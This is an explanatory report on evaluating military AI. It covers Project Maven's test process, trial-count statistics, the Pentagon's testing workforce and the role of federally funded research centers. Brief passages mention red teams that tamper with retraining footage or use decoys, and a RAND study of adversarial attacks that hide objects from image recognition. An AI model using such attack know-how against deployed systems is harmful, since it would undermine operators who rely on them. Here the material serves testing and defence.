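# Who Has the Expertise to Evaluate Military AI: Contractors, Research Centers, AI Developers and Government Staff

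## What does testing a military AI system involve, and who takes part?

In the military, test and evaluation means running a system under set conditions and judging from the results whether it does what its users need. Armed forces test aircraft, missiles and radios before relying on them, and now must do the same with artificial intelligence (AI), such as programs that pick out vehicles in drone video or language models that summarise intelligence reports. In the United States, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since September 2025, is responsible for this work. But much of the skill and data needed is outside government. Companies train the models and know most about them, government-sponsored research centers advise on how to test them, and commercial firms sell testing as a service.

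The Pentagon has long divided testing into two kinds. Developmental testing happens during design, when the builder and the program office (the government office buying the system) look for faults and check the product against its specifications. Operational testing assesses whether the system is useful in combat by having typical military users operate it in realistic conditions. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, a study for the Air Force by the National Academies (2023), explains that aircraft go through the two in sequence. An aircraft that fails developmental testing returns to its engineers, one that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, and one that passes both can go to operational units.

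Assurance, a broader term, means justified confidence, backed by recorded evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. That evidence includes test results, safety analyses, records of where the training data came from, and limits on how commanders may use the system. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Pentagon and the research organisation MITRE, propose building assurance around explicit claims. For example, a claim might be that a vehicle detector finds nine in ten trucks on open roads in daylight. Someone then has to produce evidence that it does.

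### From the builder's tests to the field

Software that detects vehicles in drone video is a good example because the Pentagon's first large AI program, Project Maven, began with it. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Maven in April 2017. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow, data-heavy problem where no lives were at stake and occasional failures would do little harm. Trajectory Magazine reported in *Operationalizing Project Maven* that by December the team had sent its first product to the Middle East, an algorithm for identifying objects in footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones.

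The National Academies provide the fullest account of how Maven tested its software. It is partly an insider's account, since Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, sat on the study committee. Maven also worked outside the usual purchasing process. The main source for the formal steps a similar program would now follow is the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing of AI.

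The work starts with people drawing boxes around the vehicles in thousands of video frames. The program then divides the footage. The developer trains the model on one portion and uses a second, the validation set, to adjust the training settings. The developer and testers share a third portion so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The manual also requires an independent test set that shares no footage with the others and that the developer never receives.

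The vendor runs the first tests. Suppose the footage contains 100 vehicles and the software draws 90 boxes, 81 of which surround a vehicle. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 90%. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it finds, is 81%. Evaluators usually count a box as correct if it overlaps enough with the vehicle's true outline, and lowering the required overlap can raise both scores without any change in the software.

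Government testing follows. Maven's staff set performance benchmarks for each algorithm and repeated the vendors' tests on withheld footage. Few of them had tested AI before, so they relied on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Army and Air Force research laboratories, and several companies that had fielded models. The model then went through trials in an integration laboratory, where the team could check it alongside the other software it had to work with, and then through live flights. This division of labour is an old one. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Academies study of defense systems in general, recommended that contractors do most component testing and that both the contractor and the Pentagon test the full system.

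In a formal program, a service test agency then takes over. Each military service has one, separate from the office buying the system. For the drone software, the agency would have ordinary analysts work with real or simulated video feeds. It would record how accurately the analysts and the software do the job together, how heavy the workload is, and whether the analysts notice the software's errors. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the independent test office) reviews and approves the test plans if the program is on its oversight list. Maven had no formal performance requirements to test against. Its staff translated the metrics into terms analysts could use, and a model went into service when the team and its users agreed it performed adequately.

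Testing continued after fielding. In 2019 or 2020 a vendor delivered an update to a computer-vision model already in use. Every earlier update had improved the model's scores on Maven's tests, but this one scored worse than the version it was meant to replace. The team ran more test data and got the same result. Users needed the update immediately, and the team considered fielding it on the assumption that the tests were wrong, but held it back. It turned out that the vendor had lost several key data scientists over a few months, and that their replacements knew the model less well and had not tested the update enough. The government found the problem the vendor had missed because it had its own footage and people willing to trust an unwelcome result.

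### Why AI makes this harder

A tester of conventional equipment can usually reason from a few measurements to many cases. If an aircraft handles well at two speeds, aerodynamic theory gives testers reason to expect that it will handle well at speeds in between. The Pentagon's developmental test office explains on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that machine learning has no comparable theory and that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in output. A detector that finds a truck in one video frame may miss it in the next because a shadow has moved. The possible inputs are also unlimited, since the truck could be on any road, in any weather, seen from any angle, and covered with whatever an enemy has draped over it.

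Results also depend on the footage used to train the model. A detector trained on desert roads in summer may do badly in snow, and testing it on more desert footage would not reveal the problem. The 2024 manual therefore requires the independent test set to include examples unlike the training data.

When a test exposes a weakness, the cause is hard to find. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that most have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. An engineer can take apart a failed actuator, but a tester who finds that the software misses white pickup trucks has only a pattern of errors and perhaps a guess about the training data. Retraining may fix the fault, but it can also change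 behaviour elsewhere, so the tester has to rerun cases that the old version passed.

AI systems may also change much faster than older command software, which received block upgrades every couple of years and so left time for testing in stages. Shanahan told a Washington audience in 2025 that AI updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The National Academies concluded that the clear line between developmental and operational testing, which had served the Air Force for 70 years, does not work for AI. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a MITRE briefing for the developmental test office, likewise recommend treating testing as a process that begins at the start of a system's life, instead of the usual single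 event. That seems right, but it requires people with scarce skills to be available all the time.

The written rules also fit some kinds of AI much better than others. The 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, the method behind most vehicle detectors. As issued, it excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, until test procedures mature. The February 2025 guidebook leaves most guidance on testing generative AI to later editions. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are generative models, have moved into defense work, according to a commentary in Breaking Defense (2026).

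### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the Pentagon wants 95% confidence that a detector succeeds at least 99% of the time. Each trial is one drone pass over a vehicle, and a success is a correct detection. If the true success rate were exactly 99%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n. The tester needs enough trials that a system no better than 99% would succeed in all of them less than 5% of the time. The chance is just above 5% at 298 trials and 4.95% at 299, so the test requires 299 independent trials without a failure.

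Allowing one failure makes the test longer. The tester must now add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

This sum first drops below 0.05 at 473 trials. The tester has to choose between the two designs in advance, because a tester who plans for 299 trials, sees one failure and continues to 473 gives the system two chances to pass. That raises the risk of approving a system whose true success rate is exactly 99% from 5% to about 7.6%.

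The number of trials needed rises quickly with the required success rate. A 90% requirement takes 29 trials without a failure, and a 99.9% requirement takes 2,995. A strict test can also reject good systems. A detector that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as a 99% requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

All of this applies to one version of the model. A model replaced every month would need 3,588 trials a year for full testing, with no failures permitted. If each round takes three weeks, the result describes the model in use for only about one week before the next version arrives. A monthly cycle is a realistic assumption, given the Pentagon's target of deploying new models within 30 days. Evaluators can carry some evidence over from one version to the next, and Maven's later updates mostly needed shorter tests than the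 early ones. But a shorter test depends on the judgment that little of importance has changed, and the bad update of 2019–20 came after a series of good ones.

Trials can be run quickly. The National Academies reported that one company working on Maven built tools that cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. Replaying stored video through new software takes little work once people have labelled the video. It is harder to get trials that are independent and representative. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames are about ten seconds of video, probably of the same truck on the same road. Even separate clips from one flight share the same light, altitude and camera. Counting these frames or clips as independent trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so testers need footage from many flights, places and seasons.

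Representative trials are harder still, because nobody has footage of future wars. Simulation can fill some of the gap, but it can also mislead. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA built software for aerial dogfighting that beat a human pilot in simulation. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots aboard kept switching it off, often because of the manoeuvres that had impressed people in the simulator. Josh Wallin, who wrote *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of Pentagon AI testing from the think tank CNAS, described the episode at the event where Shanahan spoke. He advised involving operators well before operational testing begins.

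### What an evaluator needs, and who has it

To judge a system like the drone detector, evaluators need the technical skill to design trials, do the statistics and understand how learned models fail. They also need access to the system and its data, which for AI can include the training footage and the model's internal settings. They need to know enough about operations to tell which conditions matter and which mistakes an analyst can tolerate. Finally, they need the authority to stop a system or to report on it to someone who can. Maven's team could have had the skill, access and knowledge and still fielded the bad update if nobody had been free to delay it.

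Uniformed and civilian government testers work in the services' developmental test organisations and in the service test agencies. They know operations and have a formal right to report what they find. Their AI skill is uneven, and their access to a system's data and models depends heavily on the contract. The 2024 manual directs test organisations to work with program managers so that contracts provide access to datasets, models and training methods. A program office that leaves out those terms may find it hard to buy the access later.

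The independent test office has the most formal authority. By law it oversees operational testing and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It relies on the service test agencies for much of what it knows about how a system performed, and it has taken technical advice from outside government.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office, contributes technical skill and shared tools. It was formed in 2022 and placed under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the office's briefing on its work, describes its aim of helping working-level testers with no AI background reach "an ~80-90% solution", which leaves the hardest part to specialists. Under the 2024 manual, the office issues guidance on AI testing, but the independent test office still approves operational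 test plans for major programs.

Federally funded research centers are privately run and government-sponsored, and they get special access to data in return for limits on their other business. MITRE runs several, and so does the Institute for Defense Analyses. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), by institute staff, presents the Pentagon's own testing guidebook to practitioners. The centers typically have skill, good access and some knowledge of operations, but they can only advise and cannot stop a program. The Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped Maven is a university-affiliated research center, which is a similar category. Jane Pinelis advised the independent test office while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, moved to the Johns Hopkins laboratory to lead Maven's testing, and later ran AI testing inside the Pentagon.

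Testing contractors are commercial firms that test systems, build test tools or staff a test office. They bring technical skill and can often add people faster than the government can hire them. Their contract determines what they have access to, and their knowledge of operations depends on whom they employ. Any authority stays with the client.

AI developers are the companies that train the models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and the vendors that supplied Maven. They know the most about the technical workings of their own products and have the fullest access to them. Often they alone control the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run the model independently. They usually know much less about how a unit will use the software, and they have no official say in whether it is ready for combat.

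## How much testing expertise do uniformed and civilian government staff have?

The US government employs thousands of people who test military equipment for a living. Many of them know more than any software company about how forces fight and how equipment fails in the field. Nobody knows how many can test AI, because the Pentagon has not finished identifying which of its staff have AI skills.

### Where the government's testers work

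The services organise testing differently. The Army Test and Evaluation Command does both developmental and operational testing. The Air Force divides the work between the Air Force Test Center, which concentrates on developmental testing, and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. The Navy's service test agency is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force. Test wings fly or run the trials, and ranges are the areas of land, sea and airspace where the trials take place.

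In 2022 the Air Force gave the commander of the 96th Operations Group, a test unit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a second job as its chief of AI test and operations. The National Academies welcomed the appointment but found that the post lacked the authority to change testing across the service. The commander also pointed out that programs pay Eglin for their tests, which suits trials planned well in advance but works badly for urgent AI tests.

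Test ranges are also short of money. The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, identifies about $6.5 billion in unfunded construction at test facilities. At the recent rate of about $100 million a year, clearing that backlog would take about 65 years.

Government staff can still build advanced test facilities themselves. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots fly simulated F-35 fighters against dense simulated enemy defences that no open-air range can reproduce. Navy, Air Force and intelligence staff designed and built most of the simulator's core, and the government owns it. Engineers checked the simulator by repeating real F-35 test flights in it and comparing the results. But the government still needed the F-35's manufacturer to supply the simulated aircraft, which runs the fighter's own flight software.

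The Pentagon's AI office supports all these organisations, but its position in the department has been unsettled. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that delays in issuing key policy documents had left the office's responsibilities unclear to the rest of the department. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts warned that moving the office under the under secretary for research and engineering would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had helped it work faster, but he was talking about delivering AI rather than testing it.

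### What an AI tester should be able to do

The Pentagon's official description of the job, the DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, lists the tasks, knowledge and skills it requires. The specialist decides how rigorous a test should be, runs statistical tests of hypotheses, and attacks AI tools in realistic conditions to see whether they hold up. The specialist also studies how people use the system and turns a unit's operational needs into testable requirements. Finally, the specialist builds an assurance case, an organised argument with evidence, for the commanders and officials who must decide whether to rely on the system.

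The required knowledge includes machine learning theory, programming, network security, cloud computing and the law on data and privacy. Few people have all of that. The description combines the work of a statistician, a machine learning engineer, a security tester and a military tester, and would better describe a small team. It is useful as a standard, but it does not show how many of the Pentagon's people meet it.

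### What the workforce figures show

The *Test and Evaluation Workforce Report* (August 2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, has the best official count. Nearly 10,000 people work in test and evaluation, of whom about 80% are civilians and somewhat under 2,000 are in uniform. The Air Force, whose figures include the Space Force, has the largest share. Engineers are the biggest civilian group, followed by mathematicians and statisticians. This mix of skills is a good base for AI testing, since much of the work is experimental design and statistics.

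The figure covers only testers in the acquisition workforce, the staff who develop and buy equipment. It excludes contractors and the staff who operate and maintain the major ranges. The Defense Science Board described these range staff as ineligible for testing certificates because they are not part of the acquisition workforce.

Every tester in the acquisition workforce must earn one of two certificates. The foundational certificate requires three online courses totalling 40 hours, and staff have three years from starting the job to earn it. The practitioner certificate requires five more courses totalling 133 hours and has a five-year deadline. All eight courses together take a little over four working weeks. They cover the purchasing process, systems engineering, and how to plan, run and report a test, but none of their descriptions mentions AI.

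Specialist training is supposed to come afterwards, through credentials that combine several courses with a final project or assessment. In July 2025 the Pentagon had 17 testing credentials at some stage of preparation and had fully released one, on statistical methods for designing tests. The AI testing credential had not been fully released, although the National Academies had listed it among the planned credentials in 2023. Testers could already take some of the courses for unfinished credentials. They must also complete 80 hours of further learning every two years, which they could spend on AI. Some will also have learned machine learning at university or in an earlier job.

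The workforce report cannot show how many have done so. The Pentagon has a scheme for describing the skills of specialists within a profession, but it has not divided test and evaluation into specialties, so it has no description of the skills of AI testers. Engineers who test neural networks are in the same category as those who test landing gear. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering lists a thorough analysis of gaps in the testing workforce among its ideas for the future.

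### Why nobody can count the AI specialists

The same problem affects the Pentagon's AI staff as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The Pentagon therefore could not assess the state of that workforce or forecast how many people it would need.

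The cause is mostly administrative. Personnel databases record each civilian's occupation under a government-wide code, such as 1550 for computer science or 1560 for data science, and each service has its own codes for its uniformed members. A computer scientist who tests target-recognition software and one who maintains a payroll system can have the same code. To tell them apart, the department has to add a second code for the work each person does. It had approved five AI job roles by August 2023, but it had not assigned anyone to finish coding them into the databases or set a deadline.

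In 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the AI office's predecessor, interviewed staff from 16 defense organisations. Eleven said they had not started an AI workforce strategy, partly because that workforce had not been defined. The center then surveyed civilians who said they did AI work. Operations researchers were the largest group among the 93 who replied, at more than a quarter. Computer scientists were one of several smaller groups, which also included meteorologists. GAO cautioned that the survey was too small to describe the whole department, but the results suggest that counting only computer scientists would miss many of the people who do AI work.

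GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for identifying the workforce, set a timeline, and make its personnel plans consistent. In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to code the job roles by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the related recommendation fully. It also promised to finish acting on the recommendation about responsibility by March 2027. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO listed the first two recommendations as open and the third as partly addressed. GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a later GAO review. In that review GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

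Several speakers told the National Academies that the Air Force also had no baseline of AI testing skills, and the committee called for a survey of the service's whole workforce. It suggested adapting an online assessment that the Air Force had created in 2019 to find people who could program. The committee described a "dearth" of AI testing expertise. This was an informed opinion, since its members had spent months talking to testers, but they could not measure the shortage without a baseline.

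### Three of ten posts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, provides more recent staffing figures. It reviews Responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy while speeding their adoption. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. That month, the AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganised, according to Bot Mutiny.

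The division's seven vacancies are a documented shortage, but they can't be counted as seven missing testers because its work goes beyond testing. Officials said its task was to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to remove policy obstacles to the use of AI. One of its ten authorised posts was for an ethicist. Dividing 378 uses among three people would give a misleading workload, because the division supports the rest of the department while the services and agencies are responsible for most of the work on their own systems. In 2023 the AI office also had a separate AI assurance division, which supplied model test plans and assessments by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The vacancies leave the central office with fewer people to produce guidance, improve tools and help units that have never tested AI before.

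GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are meant to discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. AI office officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that working together would have eased problems they had during those months. The Air Force, for example, had trouble obtaining other organisations' practices while it set up its own oversight. The council was meeting again by the time of the review but had no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

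The council does not run tests or approve systems, so its absence did not stop any testing, but the services lost a place to learn from one another's mistakes. GAO also asked ten services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each, and two of the answers are relevant to testing. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where much military testing has to happen. The Air Force reported that, because companies' models were proprietary, it had too little information about data, algorithms or the models themselves. Filling the seven vacancies would not by itself solve either problem. GAO cautioned that the answers do not represent the whole department.

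### What service members know that outsiders do not

An outside engineer can count the trucks that the drone software misses, but an intelligence analyst who has worked a night shift can explain which misses matter. Missing one truck in a column of thirty may change nothing, while missing the only truck at a crossroads may get people killed. The analyst also knows how long people actually look at each alert, what they do when the video link fails, and which warnings they have learned to ignore. A tester needs this knowledge to choose realistic conditions and set a meaningful pass mark.

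After Project Maven's first models went into service, the team relied on users' comments to improve them. The National Academies concluded that AI requires designers, testers and users to work together much more closely and continuously than conventional equipment does. They proposed training some testers to work inside operational units and see a model's errors as they happened.

Service members also know how an enemy is likely to behave. For decades the Air Force has trained its pilots against "red air", crews who fly as the enemy would. The National Academies wanted similar teams for AI that would imitate a capable rival's methods and assume an attack at every stage, from the training data to the fielded system. For the drone software, such a team might park decoys, drape nets over trucks or tamper with the footage used for retraining. Companies can also run such attacks and are often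 better at the technical side, but they usually have less access to secret intelligence on what a particular enemy has and how it fights.

Outsiders can acquire some of this knowledge by hiring veterans, but it goes out of date. A pilot who left the service five years ago may not know the tactics adopted since. Field experience also can't replace measurement. An analyst who has watched the software find a couple of dozen trucks in a row may feel sure of it, but so few trials are weak evidence that it is reliable. The best tests draw on analysts to decide what to try and statisticians to judge how far to trust the results.

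### Testers often arrive too late

Skilled testers can do little without data, and they often join a program after officials have decided what data the contractor must provide. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reviewed department-wide testing policy and eight weapons programs. Officials from nearly half of these programs told GAO they had not consulted testers when writing the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the system. Navy operational testers said they generally had no part in writing these plans. Army testers had to go through the program manager to get data.

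Air Force developmental testers told GAO that programs usually set up their test teams too late, and that in some cases it took an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from the contractor. These were digital models of conventional weapons, but the same problem applies to AI. If an AI system is updated monthly, a year's delay means that twelve versions come out before the government can test one properly.

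Testers also depend on programs for money. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that programs with small budgets struggle to invest in digital test tools, and that testers have no funds of their own for them. This is stronger evidence than general complaints about a talent shortage, because GAO checked the interviews against policies and program documents and found the same weaknesses. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. In November 2025, after receiving GAO's draft, the department ordered its own changes, which included modernising test facilities but also reducing oversight of testing.

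### How the government loses technical skill

Rotation both helps and hurts military testing. Test pilots move between test units and operational or training squadrons throughout their careers, which keeps their knowledge of tactics current. Rotation is harder on AI skill. If an officer with no background in AI spends the first year of a three-year tour learning, the unit gets two years of skilled work before it has to start again. The officer would also leave two years before the deadline for the practitioner certificate.

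The loss is greater if the next job has nothing to do with AI. The National Academies warned that the Air Force had too few AI testers to use them that way, and recommended recording their skills and tracking them throughout their careers, as the military does for cyber specialists. According to GAO, the Air Force has since created personnel markers for AI experience. These make tracking possible, but they help only if the people who assign officers to posts take them into account.

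Civilians provide most of the workforce's continuity because they outnumber uniformed staff and can stay much longer. The greater risk to retaining them is probably pay. Officials in more than one military department told GAO that they struggled to match private salaries for people with the digital skills that modern testing requires. The Defense Science Board also reported high turnover and problems with hiring and retention. Both accounts are plausible, especially given industry's demand for AI skills, but neither included a turnover rate for AI testers. Nobody could have calculated one because the Pentagon has not established who its AI testers are.

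The independent test office lost specialists in some kinds of weapons because of cuts in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

Soon after the AI office opened, its head of testing, Jon Elliott, told a Pentagon symposium that testers were always scarce and that those who also knew AI were very hard to find, as Harper reported in *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*. This was one official's impression, and he had an interest in getting more staff, but he was also the person trying to hire them. Elliott saw two options: recruit AI specialists and teach them how the military tests, or teach experienced testers how AI works. The experienced testers would have to give up old habits, such as judging a vehicle's reliability by driving it 5,000 miles around a track.

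The National Academies expected that the Air Force alone could not build an AI testing workforce fast enough to meet demand in the five years to 2028. They also expected courses written by people with long experience of AI to work better than relying mainly on retraining existing testers. Few Air Force organisations had enough expertise in both AI and testing, so the National Academies recommended that federally funded and university-affiliated research centers run the training.

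## What do federally funded research centers contribute, and how independent are they?

The research centers that the National Academies wanted to train the Air Force's testers are an unusual kind of contractor, called federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The Pentagon sponsors ten of them. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress (Gallo 2026), traces the model to the Second World War. Officials then, as now, thought the government was too inflexible to recruit and keep enough scientists. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to the centers, so they can often employ specialists whom a government office would struggle to hire.

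### How the bargain works

The rules for these centers are in *FAR Part 35* (2025), a rewritten part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing. Before setting up a center, an agency must show that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet a long-term research need as effectively. The agency must also have enough expertise to review the center's performance. This expertise requirement is demanding in AI, where the Pentagon cannot yet identify its own specialists.

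The military service or Pentagon office responsible for a center is its primary sponsor. It signs an agreement with the organisation that runs the center. The agreement sets out the center's mission and the limits on its other work, and lasts up to five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review how the center has performed and whether it is still needed. The sponsor then awards a contract without competition, which the law allows when the purpose is to maintain an essential research capability.

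Individual projects come from "work sponsors", the offices that want something studied or tested. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), a work sponsor sets the requirements, proposes a research design, identifies the money and monitors progress. The primary sponsor checks that the project suits the center before approving it.

The center gets access to government and supplier data that an ordinary contractor would not see, including sensitive and proprietary data. For the drone software, that could mean secret footage and the vendor's training records. A vendor has good reason to keep such records from a rival, but less reason to keep them from an organisation that sells no competing product. The Army used similar reasoning in 2016, when it gave a study to RAND's Arroyo Center. The study required knowledge of defense planning scenarios, and that knowledge would have given an industry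 contractor an advantage over its competitors.

In return, the center may not do commercial work or compete with companies for government contracts, except the contract to run a research center. It must be free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. MITRE's *FFRDCs*, a guide to the centers, calls the ban on competing their defining feature. It also says that the Pentagon allows only nonprofits to run its centers, although the general regulation also permits companies.

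### How university-affiliated laboratories differ

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped Maven, was once a federally funded research center but is now a university-affiliated one. There are 15 university-affiliated centers, all with Pentagon sponsors. Like federally funded centers, they have long relationships with the department, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. But they must belong to a university and have education as part of their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for public and private research contracts.

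The Department of Defense's management plan for university-affiliated laboratories limits that freedom by generally barring them from competing with industry for development or production work that uses expertise they built up through noncompetitive contracts. These laboratories also receive lighter oversight than federally funded centers. A federally funded center's primary sponsor must approve every project before it goes on contract, whereas a university-affiliated laboratory's primary sponsor oversees policy and contracts. A laboratory with more outside customers depends less on any one of them, but it has more relationships that could create a conflict of interest in an evaluation.

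Their defense work goes well beyond AI. *Johns Hopkins APL Lands $390M Air Force Research IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) reports an Air Force contract worth up to $390 million for research on space, re-entry test beds and combat systems.

### What the centers do for AI testing

The centers vary greatly in size and purpose. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) gives the figures below for defense work in fiscal year 2021, excluding intelligence programs. A staff year is 1,810 hours of paid technical work, roughly what one employee works in a year.

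| Center | Main role | Staff years | Pentagon funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE National Security Engineering Center | Systems engineering | 2,042 | $777.4 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory (MIT) | Research and prototypes | 1,134 | $726.5 million |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, Systems and Analyses Center | Studies and analysis | 498 | $174.7 million |
| Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) | Studies and analysis | 255 | $95.6 million |
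| Software Engineering Institute (Carnegie Mellon) | Software research | 203 | $83.7 million |
| RAND National Defense Research Institute | Studies and analysis | 169 | $63.3 million |

These figures cover everything from radar to military pay, and GAO did not report AI testing separately. The centers' published research gives a better idea of what they contribute to that testing.

The Institute for Defense Analyses has studied how to measure people's trust in automated systems. In *Initial validation of the trust of automated systems test (TOAST)*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) tested a nine-item questionnaire on a military-affiliated group and a civilian one. In both groups, the answers fell into two clusters: how well people understood the system and how well they thought it performed. Scores on both clusters predicted scores on related measures. A service test agency could give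 such a questionnaire to the analysts who watch drone video, but it would still have to measure the software's accuracy separately, because analysts can trust inaccurate software.

Lincoln Laboratory has shown that people's opinions of an AI system can differ greatly from its results. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play a cooperative card game with two AI partners. One partner followed rules written by programmers, and the other had learned to play through trial and error. The teams' scores did not differ statistically, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally disliked the learned one. A card game is very different from combat, but the experiment shows why operational testers need to study users' opinions of a system as well as its scores.

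Another Lincoln experiment tested the common assumption that people can check an autonomous system more easily if engineers write its required behaviour in formal logic. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether sets of logical rules would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. They were right only 45% of the time on average. Precise specifications may still help a computer to check a system, but a person's approval of them is weak evidence that the system is safe.

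RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined how much the military should worry about attacks meant to hide objects from image-recognition software. It found that many were impractical because the attacker would need to know too much about the system or could not deliver the attack in the field. Older methods of hiding were often cheaper and more effective. These findings help testers decide what to focus on, although they may be less reliable now that AI tools have made technical attacks easier to design.

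Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute and partners including the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit released xBD in 2019, a collection of satellite images taken before and after disasters. Developers and testers can use its labels, which cover about 850,000 buildings, to compare models that assess damage. MITRE worked with Microsoft and others on a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, first released in 2020, which red teams can use to plan tests. CNA has concentrated more on policy and naval operations, but its customers include the independent test office.

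Most of this published work covers methods, tools and general findings. The centers also evaluate particular military systems, and the Institute for Defense Analyses works on operational testing, but the public rarely sees the results. Outsiders can therefore judge the centers' research much better than their evaluations of real systems.

### What the auditors found

GAO's 2019 audit covered spending on all ten centers and examined the five that mainly produce studies (the Institute for Defense Analyses, CNA and RAND's three centers). From 2013 to 2018, the Pentagon committed about $2 billion a year to the ten, excluding intelligence programs and capital equipment. About $400 million of that went to the five study centers, which started around 600 projects a year.

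GAO found that neither the department nor the primary sponsors tracked whether anyone carried out the centers' recommendations. RAND had begun keeping its own records for its Air Force center in 2015, and the Navy was building a database. Some officials warned against drawing too much from such records, because a useful study may present options or explain a problem without recommending anything. That objection is fair for a study of recruiting policy but weaker for testing, where a center may report a specific fault and someone should know whether the program fixed it.

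The Army and the Pentagon collected ratings for two RAND centers they sponsor and reported overwhelmingly positive results. The Air Force's 2015 review of its RAND center highlighted 28 of 207 projects to show how useful the work had been, but an Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples. The examples show that some of the work was valuable, but they provide little information about the other 179 projects.

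The 2022 audit examined how sponsors justified awarding contracts without competition. All the sponsors had looked for alternatives, some more thoroughly than others. The Software Engineering Institute's sponsor asked 91 of the institute's customers what other sources they had considered. The Navy, which sponsors CNA, hired an outside firm that narrowed 1,645 possible alternatives to 21. All 21 could do the work in their own areas of expertise, but the Navy concluded that only CNA had all the expertise needed.

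That standard favours the incumbent. It makes sense if the Navy needs a single adviser who understands how its ships, tactics and budgets fit together, but less sense for a discrete task such as attacking an image-recognition model, which a specialist firm might do better. According to six of the ten justifications that GAO reviewed, other sources could meet some of the sponsor's requirements.

GAO also found a gap in central oversight. Sponsors did not have to send their annual performance assessments to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, which manages the whole program, so the office might have to wait for a review held only once every five years. Some sponsors had resisted its requests for details of individual projects, and sponsors of six centers said they struggled to measure effectiveness. The Pentagon agreed to require annual performance information in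 its next update of the governing policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.77* (2018). In May 2026, Gallo still listed ordering that change as an option for Congress.

Gallo's figures for fiscal year 2024 add up to about $4.8 billion of federally funded research and development at the ten centers. That total is not directly comparable to GAO's $2.6 billion for 2021, which covers only Pentagon commitments.

### Independence from industry

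The conflict-of-interest rules are strictest about money from companies. A person has a conflict if a financial interest, a second job or a family tie could affect their findings. An organisation has one if its other interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair competitive advantage.

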